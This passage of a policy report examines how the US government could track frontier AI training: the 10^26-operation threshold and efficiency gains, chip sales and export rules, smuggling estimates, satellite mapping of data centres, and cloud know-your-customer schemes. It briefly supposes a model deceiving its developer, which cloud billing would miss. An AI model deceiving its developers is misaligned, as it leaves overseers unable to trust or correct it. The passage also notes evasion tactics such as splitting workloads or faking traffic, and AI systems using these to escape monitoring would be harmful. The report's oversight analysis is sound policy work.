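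But the sixfold figure is very uncertain, because the three Llama families give different values of k, and small differences in k have large effects. The table shows what a run of 10^26 operations shrinks to after three years at several of the paper's rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Operations needed after three years | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Lowest estimate | 10^26 | 8 years |
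| 4× | Llama 2 family | 1.6 × 10^24 | 45 days |
| 6× | Central estimate | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days |
| 9× | Models with the best methods of their time | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4 days |
| 20× | Llama 3.1 family | 1.3 × 10^22 | 9 hours |
| 50× | Highest estimate | 8 × 10^20 | 33 minutes |

The top and bottom rows are hard to believe. Anthropic's 2026 models were far better than Grok-3 but trained with less compute, which would have been impossible if methods had not improved at all. The highest estimates depend on the Llama 3.1 family, which Ho and colleagues distrust but found no reason to exclude. A rate between four and nine seems reasonable, and any rate in that range would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

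An average rate may also be a poor guide for a run of a particular size, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. The design might save about 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times more efficient. If that pattern is common, methods developed for frontier models will lose some of their benefit in a much smaller run, and 4.6 × 10^23 operations will not quite be enough.

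Some reductions in training compute also depend on a larger model already existing. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a big one, so the small model's training-compute figure leaves out most of the computing that made it good. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Distillation can help a company catch up if it has access to a stronger model, but the first company to reach a new level of capability has none to copy.

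Progress in 2026 may also have been faster than the average. According to ifeng, the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about four to ten times faster since early 2026, but that the models' scores on a broad capability index had not accelerated as much. Ho and colleagues' data end in 2025, so their estimate cannot show how much the pace has changed.

### Moving the threshold, or replacing it

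The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so the 10^26 threshold could have changed. But the reports would not have given officials the information they needed to set those conditions well. Companies had to report runs above the threshold, so officials would have learned little about what developers could do below it. Outside estimates would have misled them by making the Claude models look larger than they were. BIS could have sent a separate survey under the DPA, but only if someone there had suspected a problem.

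It is also unclear which way the threshold should move. If the government wants warning of any dangerous model, such as one that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve. It should rise as the largest runs grow if the aim is to follow only the few most advanced models. Heim and Koessler saw reasons to move it in either direction. The case for raising it is that a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as computing gets cheaper, and experience may show that models above it are fairly harmless.

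Lowering the threshold tenfold to 10^25 operations, as Anthropic proposes, would help for about 15 months, by which time efficiency gains of sixfold a year would cancel out the cut. Very small companies would remain exempt for now, because a run of that size takes 10,000 H100s about 29 days.

The order's cluster reports would have stayed useful for longer, because they did not depend on the size of any training run. A cluster of 100,000 chips has the same computing power even when training becomes more efficient. The reports would have shown how much computing power American companies had available, which is closer to what Kaplan and Tadepalli consider important.

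Another approach is to set thresholds for companies instead of models. A company's revenue or research spending does not fall when its methods improve, and accountants already measure both. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists $500 million in yearly AI research spending, $500 million in yearly AI revenue and $1 billion in capital raised for AI alongside 10^26 operations. A law that required meeting only one of these thresholds would cover a rich developer even if all its training runs were small.

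A revenue test that replaces the compute threshold has a very different effect from one added to it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, California's SB 53 excludes models below its compute threshold and reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The revenue test therefore reduces the number of companies with those duties, and it does not bring in a developer whose models all fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

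Tests based on company size also have gaps. A revenue test would miss a new company with rich investors and no sales, which is a good reason to count spending or capital as well. More importantly, a company's size doesn't indicate when its next training run will start. A sensible rule might require companies that spend above a set amount to report their largest runs, whatever the size of those runs.

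### What a 10^26 report would have covered in 2026

If the quarterly reports had continued with the threshold unchanged, the government would still have learned from them who most of the leading American developers were. A company had to report if it had carried out or planned even one run above 10^26, and xAI had already passed that level with Grok-3. The reports would also have shown where the large clusters were and how powerful they were. BIS could have learned how the reporting developers protected their model weights. That information would probably have been useful for their smaller models too, since a company is likely to protect those with many of the same defences.

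Officials would have learned much less about individual models. For most of the year's Claude models, Anthropic would not have had to report the planned training run, so officials could not have estimated when the model would be ready. Anthropic also would not have had to hand over red-team results, so officials would not have learned what the model could do. For models above the threshold, the number of operations would have given only a rough idea of their abilities, and the red-team results would have been far more informative. The reports would not have covered what had gone wrong with any model.

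The standard questions would probably not have revealed internal use either. Kaplan's charts include three Claude models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic has not released. The newest scores 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Kaplan's statement about compute covers only released models, so it is unclear whether any of the three passed 10^26. Even if one did, the questions would not have revealed that Anthropic was already using the strongest of them internally. The public learned that from a caption in Kaplan's article.

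## Chip sales, export licences and data-centre construction

A company's total computing power is hard to hide. Chips cross borders on the way to a data centre, chipmakers publish the revenue from them, and the data centre needs land, permits and enough electricity for a city. The US government receives some of the resulting records automatically, but has to search for others in the same public sources as everyone else.

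| Record | Who holds it | How often it changes | Does the US government see it by right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence applications | BIS | With each application | Yes |
| Customs filings | Each country's customs authority | With each shipment; many countries publish monthly totals | Yes for US imports and exports; for other countries, usually only published totals |
| Chip sales | Chipmakers and distributors | Constantly; listed companies publish revenue every quarter | Only published figures, unless BIS orders a survey |
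| Grid connection requests | Utilities and grid operators | When a customer proposes or changes a project | Not routinely |
| Building and air permits | Local and state authorities | When an owner applies or changes its plans | Many are public, but scattered across local databases |
| Satellite images | Commercial operators and governments | Every few days for coarse images; on request for sharp ones | It can buy them or use its own satellites |

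### Export licences and customs filings

An exporter that needs a licence tells BIS who the buyer and end user are, what the goods are for, and how many it wants to ship. This is the most detailed hardware record the government holds, because it links particular chips to a customer before the chips are shipped. BIS can also ask for more, as in its 2026 rule on selling the H200, an older Nvidia chip, to China, which makes applicants certify that the sales will not leave American customers short. The think tank IFP considers such a shortage a real risk, citing reports that Nvidia moved production capacity from H200s to newer chips to meet American demand.

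The main limit of export data as a replacement for training reports is that a company needs no export licence to buy chips for use in the United States, where most American frontier training takes place. BIS can learn a great deal from export data about a shipment of a few thousand chips to the Middle East, but the data does not cover 100,000 chips going to Texas.

Customs filings cover more, since they include chips entering the country. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so even chips for American buyers generally arrive as imports, many of them inside finished servers. But the importer may be a server manufacturer or a distributor, and customs forms do not record what the machines will be used to train. Chips that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia leave no American customs record.

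Researchers can fill part of that gap with other countries' trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an October 2026 estimate that combines customs records from around the world with domestic production figures. By that estimate, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China made itself. For the first half of 2026 the American share was 78 per cent, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share was about 18 per cent when measured by number of chips rather than computing power, because Chinese buyers rely more on weaker chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an earlier list of known machines, gives a similar American share of 75 per cent, so the broad picture is probably right. Export licences can therefore cover at most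 about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

The details are much less certain, because customs codes are broad. Nvidia files complete systems under one code and graphics cards under another. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, pointed out in April 2025 that the codes alone cannot separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia were surging at the time. Smuggling may have been the reason, or Malaysian firms may have been processing the goods before sending them on, or buyers may have been stocking up before new American export controls took effect on 15 May.

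### The AI Diffusion Rule

Those controls were the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued a week before Biden left office in January 2025. It would have extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to almost the whole world, with exceptions for 18 close allies and for small orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year per buyer. Most other countries would have faced a limit on the total computing power they could import.

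The rule mainly required reports from companies that ran large data centres. A company could apply for "validated end user" status, which let it receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to give BIS information about its sites, security and ownership, and report regularly on the chips it held.

A cloud company that wanted this status worldwide also had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. An American company had to keep at least half in the United States. Checking these percentages requires knowing the total, so companies would in practice have had to account for their domestic chips too. The rule would have given BIS something close to a count of the chips held by the largest American owners, which no other export control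 did.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations, although American and allied companies had wide exemptions. BIS would have learned of such a model from the licence application, but only after the developer had trained it, and only if the developer wanted to send the weights abroad.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The government gave up the near-worldwide licensing data, the reports from validated end users under the new terms, and the notice of model weights going abroad. Licensing fell back on older controls centred on China and a list of other countries. The loss was substantial for tracking hardware but smaller for tracking training runs, because even a validated end user would not have had to report what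 its customers were training.

### Counting chips from sales figures

Chipmakers know almost exactly how many chips they sell, but few publish the number, so outsiders estimate it by dividing revenue by average price. A hypothetical company that earned $30 billion from AI chips sold a million of them if the average price was $30,000, but 1.25 million if it was $24,000. A modest error in the price can therefore leave 250,000 chips out of the estimate.

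Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, applies this method to Nvidia, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide Nvidia's revenue among chip models. It then converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with an H100's. Google's TPUv7, one of its newer chips, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

In most of the database's 90 per cent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, partly because Epoch AI could check its model against the company's disclosure that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. The figures for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least reliable. All the figures count chips delivered to customers, and a delivered chip takes time to start working in a data centre.

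In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The estimates appear quickly. By 4 November 2026, Epoch AI had calculated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it supplies to Google in the third quarter. These were equal to 2 million H100s, enough for about 20 clusters at the 2023 order's threshold.

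No public government count matches this. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data to chart the growth of AI clusters, and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. BIS could do better fairly cheaply, because a handful of chip designers account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power. It could use the Defense Production Act to ask each of them every quarter how many units they sold. That would remove most of the uncertainty about sales, though not about where the chips went next.

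### How much smuggling distorts the counts

Smuggling is the main reason a chip may not be at its recorded location. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate comes from two separate calculations. The first, which gives about 530,000, starts with court cases and press investigations into chips that left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second, which gives about 700,000, multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each seems to handle. The agreement is encouraging, but both ranges are very wide. In the first calculation, investigators may have found anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent of the diverted chips.

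Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the known alleged diversions, by Epoch AI's figures. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. The rest may have gone to China, though Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

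Other estimates are somewhat lower, but the ranges overlap. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The purchases that researchers can document individually are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about half a year.

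Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese importers have less reason to hide them than the exporters do. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and the servers may not all have contained AI chips.

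Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In a written statement, he added that no company could stop smuggling alone, denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said Nvidia had developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). If Nvidia, the seller with the most information about Megaspeed, did not suspect diversion, as Huang maintains, officials who rely on import records would have had little chance of noticing it.

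Smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so they barely change an estimate for the United States. But they make up roughly a third of China's computing power, or more than half at the top of Epoch AI's range. Chinese developers can also use chips that never enter China. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of developers renting them remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A November 2026 rule addresses such remote access.

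### Power, permits and satellite images

A large data centre is visible long before it opens. The owner asks a utility for a grid connection and a local authority for permission to build, and usually also needs an air permit because the diesel backup generators pollute. These documents can reveal the address, the number of buildings, the owner and the planned power supply. A grid operator may also publish large new requests for electricity, as happened in 2024 at MISO, which covers much of the central United States.

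Epoch AI combines such documents with satellite images and company statements to make its public map of AI data centres. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show land clearing and roof construction. For finer detail, the researchers buy commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They can then count the cooling units around a building, and even the fans on each unit.

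Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can use. The researchers estimate the number of chips as follows:

number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networking

A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment can hold 100,000 chips if each chip needs one kilowatt in total. When the researchers do not know which chips are inside, they assume the site holds the models its owner was buying at about that time.

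The method can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, however, they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. They estimate that their figure for the power supply for computing is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. The number of chips is less certain when they also have to guess the chip model.

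An official who ranked data centres by electricity alone could misjudge which has more computing power, because the choice of chip makes a large difference. In the Epoch AI data, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most electrical power, at 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has 946 megawatts but about a third more computing power, equal to 1.1 million H100s.

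The map covered 96 sites in late November 2026. On 3 December, Epoch AI estimated that it included 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Many of the missing sites use less than 100 megawatts, but a site well below that size could hold enough chips for a run of 10^26 operations. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so even a good photograph may not show what is inside.

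Better maps may exist that the public cannot see. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a satellite-based model, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by the Federation of American Scientists. A government could buy that kind of data or use its own satellites.

Satellites are more useful abroad, where American officials cannot count on permits or customs forms. Epoch AI studied a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated its capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Huawei designs its own chips, so Nvidia's sales figures would not have revealed the site. The training reports would not have revealed it either, since they did not cover foreign developers working in their own countries.

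The nearest thing to an official survey of data centres in the United States is about energy. In March 2026, the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) began three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC area. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data centre, including its electricity use, energy sources and servers. In a letter to senators, EIA's administrator called the pilots a step towards a nationwide mandatory survey, with a second round of pilots to follow in at least three more states. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) described this as the agency's first announcement of a mandatory survey.

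*Information is Power* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, recommends that Congress require such reporting. Its main argument is that without reliable figures, grid operators have to plan cautiously, which raises costs for consumers. A mandatory survey would also help officials who follow AI, because it would cover sites that outside researchers have missed. But it would be a poor way to detect training, because annual electricity use does not distinguish a data centre used to train a frontier model in the spring from one used to answer customers' questions all year.

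### From chips to training runs

Suppose an analyst correctly counts 100,000 chips at a site, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed, the chips can perform about 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. The company using them could carry out one training run just above the 2023 order's threshold, carry out ten runs of 10^25 operations that the order would not have covered, or spend the whole month serving customers. The satellite images, permits and sales records would be the same in each case.

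A chip count therefore gives only an upper limit on training, and that limit is uncertain. If the count could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 and the chips might achieve between 20 and 60 per cent of their peak, the maximum for the month is between 3.7 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^26 operations. Officials could not tell whether a run above the threshold was possible in that time, let alone whether one took place.

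Ceilings are most useful for ruling out training runs. A company with only 1,000 H100s could not complete a run of 10^26 operations in any useful time. But the ceilings for the largest sites are now so high that they rule out very little. Colossus 2 could in principle finish such a run in under three days, or in about a month using a tenth of its chips, with the rest free for other work. The Horinger site, at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's size, could finish it in five or six weeks if its chips reached the same share of their peak performance.

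Site totals can also overstate the computing power available for a single training run. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. Its national totals include chips spread across many sites and owners, and chips not yet installed.

Who uses the chips is the hardest thing to establish from outside. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. But Epoch AI notes in its ownership data that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent them, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a separate effort to estimate how much computing each leading developer uses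 for research, training and serving customers combined. Officials can use such an estimate to identify which developers have the means to train a frontier model, but to learn which of them is using a particular cluster, they would have to ask the developer or the company that rents it out.

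## What cloud providers can see and pass on

Companies that rent out AI chips usually charge by the hour, so their bills show how much computing each customer has used. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed using such records to help the US government find out who is training frontier models. BIS has proposed one rule based on a similar idea and issued another, on renting chips, in November 2026. Both rules are about foreign customers, so officials would not learn much from them about the leading American developers.

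### What is on the bill

Renting thousands of AI chips takes time because the chips are scarce and an order worth tens of millions of dollars normally involves weeks of talks with a sales team. By the end of those talks, the provider knows the customer's name, how it will pay, the type and number of chips it wants, the required speed of the links between them, and when the rental starts. Egan and Heim suspect that providers already look into who these customers are, if only to make sure they get paid.

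The provider can roughly estimate the number of operations from the chip-hours it bills. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, the customer would owe about $140 million. The provider may not know how efficiently the customer uses the chips, and the same run could take 139 million chip-hours at 20 per cent of peak speed or 46 million at 60 per cent.

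The bill also includes experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that developers may use two to four times as much computing as the final training run takes. A customer billed for 10^26 operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25, well under the threshold in the 2023 order.

The provider normally cannot see the customer's data, code or model. Contracts keep these private, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make it technically impossible for them to look. A provider can ask what the chips are for but has few ways to check the answer.

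### Telling training from serving

Developers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to run them for customers, but the two jobs tend to leave different traces. In a large training run, thousands of closely linked chips stay busy day and night for weeks. When a company serves customers, smaller groups of chips each run their own copy of the model. The load rises and falls with the users' working day, and much of the traffic comes from outside the data centre.

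Egan and Heim suggested starting with the chip-hours, the type of cluster and the way the chips are networked, all of which the provider knows from the order. They also thought patterns in network traffic could help. They expected these measures to be good enough for a provider to know when to ask the customer more questions, which is a much lower standard than proof.

The main training run of a frontier model should be fairly easy to recognise if the developer isn't hiding it. Few other customers would want 24,000 closely networked H100s running at full capacity for four months. The later stages of training are harder to identify. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write an enormous number of answers, which looks much like serving customers, as does producing synthetic data. A developer may also switch chips from serving customers to these tasks when fewer people are using its products.

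A customer could deliberately make the provider's judgement even less reliable by generating fake traffic or splitting the work among several accounts. Egan and Heim hoped customers might one day be able to prove what they had used the chips for without revealing anything else, but in 2023 this was only an idea. An official should therefore treat a provider's judgement as a good lead on a large, undisguised run, but as weak evidence that a customer with many chips has not trained anything.

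### Know your customer

"Know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their customers are and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to impose similar duties on companies that rent out large amounts of computing power.

1. The government sets a threshold in operations, at first roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, and reviews it regularly.
2. The provider keeps a running total for each customer, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
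3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider verifies the company, its directors and its real owners, and asks in general terms what the computing is for. If the checks are incomplete when the customer gets there, the provider cuts off access.
4. The provider keeps records, and reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

Under the last step, the government would not automatically hear about every frontier training run. The suggested warning signs include links to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. A well-known American developer could pass all the checks and train a model of ordinary frontier size without the provider reporting it. To replace the training reports, the government would have to ask for reports on all customers above the threshold.

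Privacy is the most obvious objection. Cloud companies attract customers partly by promising confidentiality, and Egan and Heim expected a strong reaction from industry to any rule that required providers to inspect customers' work. They proposed relying on information that providers already have for billing. That keeps the customer's model and data private, but a list of who is renting how many chips is still commercially sensitive.

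A scheme for checking cloud customers should be cheap as long as the threshold stays high, because only a handful of them train models as large as GPT-4. Checks can become expensive when they cover vast numbers of ordinary people, as they do in banking. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime.

Customers might also move to providers in countries without such rules. Egan and Heim took this risk seriously and wanted other governments to adopt the same checks. The risk seems limited for frontier training at present, because a developer could not easily find 100,000 spare chips outside the United States.

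Egan and Heim worry more about evasion. When American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers split their deposits into smaller ones. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among several providers, each of which would see only a part. The providers could compare their customer lists, but competition law may prevent this, so Egan and Heim asked for official guidance on what they may share. A single training run is awkward to split because the chips need fast links to each other, but experiments, data generation and some later training are easier to divide.

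The history of the banking rules suggests that enforcement would matter a great deal. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### The January 2024 proposal

BIS proposed its own version in January 2024. The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included the estimated number of operations and the expected start and completion dates. American developers' reports under the 2023 order did not include an expected completion date.

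This would have filled a gap in the order's cluster reports, which did not cover what a foreign customer was training. But there might have been few reports at first, because the order's default threshold for these models was again 10^26 operations.

The proposal drew on two presidential orders. The identity checks came from an order Trump signed in January 2021, which Egan and Heim had suggested as a basis for their scheme. The training reports came from Biden's 2023 order. BIS had not made the rule final when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so no provider had been required to file a training report under the rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect those reports but left in place the 2021 order, which authorizes identity checks.

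### The November 2026 rule

In 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy. On 15 November 2026, BIS announced a rule to restrict this, and the rule took effect four days later.

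The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. This is not a complete ban, because the bureau decides each application on its merits.

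The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is essentially its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 scores about 16,000 in either 16-bit or 8-bit format, because its 8-bit speed is twice as high. This avoids the ambiguity in the 2023 order's definition of a large cluster.

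Twelve million units is equal to about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit covers customers much too small to train a frontier model. Linked data centres count as one, but unconnected sites are counted separately, so a Chinese developer could perhaps rent 700 H100s at each of several sites. It would struggle to combine them for a single large run.

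A data centre still needs a licence if it begins providing this much computing to a covered company after its chips arrive. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Operators also have to investigate who owns their customers. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online, are exempt. The same chips can train a language model, so an operator will have to rely largely on what the customer tells it and on usage patterns to judge whether the exemption applies.

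BIS will receive some new records. Licence applications should show which data centre operators want to serve Chinese companies and with what hardware. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction, so BIS should learn about some of their overseas hardware. Companies might not send BIS the results of their customer checks, but export regulations generally require them to keep records for five years and hand them over on request.

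These records are about hardware and customers. They may help officials work out which Chinese companies could be training large models abroad, but a licence application is a poor substitute for a report of a particular run. If data centres respond to the rule by turning Chinese customers away, BIS will receive no applications from them. Egan and Heim had argued against a blanket ban because a provider can monitor rented chips and switch them off, while a customer that has to go elsewhere may end up where American officials can see less.

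The rule doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because export controls apply to chips that are sent or used abroad. The January 2024 proposal would have covered that case. Neither rule would have required reports on American developers using American data centres, which is how most frontier models are trained.

It is too early to judge how well the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will use the information. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. Other governments may also be slow to help. Mercer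 (2026) reported in *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* that Singapore's ministries were still consulting companies about the effects when the rule came out, although they did not condone using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls.

### When the provider is not independent

Asking cloud providers works best when the developer and the provider are separate companies with different interests. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI can train on their own machines, so no outside company has billing records for the work. Egan and Heim suggested that such companies might keep equivalent records of their own use, but thought the government would probably need new legal authority to require this. Those records would also be a form of self-reporting.

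OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies that are also major investors in them: Microsoft in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. These providers have little reason to volunteer information that might delay a model or annoy a very large customer. Google and Microsoft also build models that compete with their customers' models, so those customers have a reason to tell them as little as possible.

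This matters less for billing records than for opinions about what a customer is doing. Accountants and auditors rely on the bills, and a provider would take a serious risk by falsifying them. If OpenAI told the government that it had used a certain number of chips for three months, officials could usefully compare that figure with its providers' invoices.

### What officials would learn by asking

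While the Defense Production Act is in force, BIS could probably use it to request these records from the main American providers. They would give it good information about who is renting enough computing power to train a frontier model, and very good information about the hardware, its location and the hours used. BIS would have to ask Google, Meta and SpaceXAI directly about their own training.

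Providers could give only a rough idea of when a model will be ready. When a rental contract ends, or steady use changes to use that rises and falls each day, the main training run may be over, but the model may not be ready. A provider can describe the locks, guards and network defences that help protect the model weights at its data centres, but it may know little about which of the developer's employees can copy the weights.

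A cloud provider cannot tell from billing records what a model can do. It can learn little from them about internal use, because a developer's staff and its paying customers can put the same kind of load on the chips. Heavy use of a cluster with little outside traffic might mean that employees are using an unreleased model, but it could just as well be reinforcement learning.

Cloud providers may notice some incidents, such as a break-in at a data centre, a stolen account or an unexplained transfer of a very large file. They would probably miss a model that deceived its developer or helped someone plan an attack, because the computing would look the same as usual.

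## What developers publish and what outsiders estimate

Developers usually publish a good deal about what their models can do, which cloud providers cannot tell from billing records. Officials can read test results, safety policies and, in Anthropic's case, long reports on the dangers of its own models. But developers decide what goes into these documents, and they publish most of them after the training run is over.

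| Document | When it appears | Scale of training | Protection of weights | What the model can do | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card | Usually at release | Rarely a figure | Little detail | Many test results | Little, and only for models that come out |
| Safety framework | Before the models it covers, with later revisions | Nothing on particular runs | The level the company promises | Abilities that call for extra precautions | Varies by company |
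| Anthropic's risk report | February and August in 2026 | Not its subject | A section of its own | Assessed for the gravest dangers | Covered at length |
| Stock-market filing | Before the share sale, then every quarter | Spending and large contracts | Warnings to investors | Descriptions of products | Not required |

### Model cards and safety frameworks

A model card, which some developers call a system card, describes a new model and gives its results in tests of ability and safety. It normally comes out with the model, so officials read it at about the time the public gets access. Under BIS's proposed quarterly system, developers could have sent their first answers more than three months before the training run began.

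Some developers publish model documentation late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Google was very late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4. Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, and British lawmakers questioned the delay.

The cards also lack useful detail. Ajeya Cotra, who works with the evaluation group METR, often talks to researchers at AI companies who read their rivals' cards and risk reports to see how other companies handle practical problems such as monitoring. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains that these documents aren't detailed enough to be as helpful as they could be. Officials are unlikely to learn more from them than these researchers do.

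A safety framework is a company's published plan for dealing with dangerous models. It typically lists abilities that would worry the company, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each would require. Officials can learn from it how well the company intends to protect its model weights, but not whether it has done so or when its next training run will start.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One is that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Another is that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both decisions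 as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but a flexible framework is a poor basis for predicting what a company will do with an unreleased model.

### Anthropic's risk report

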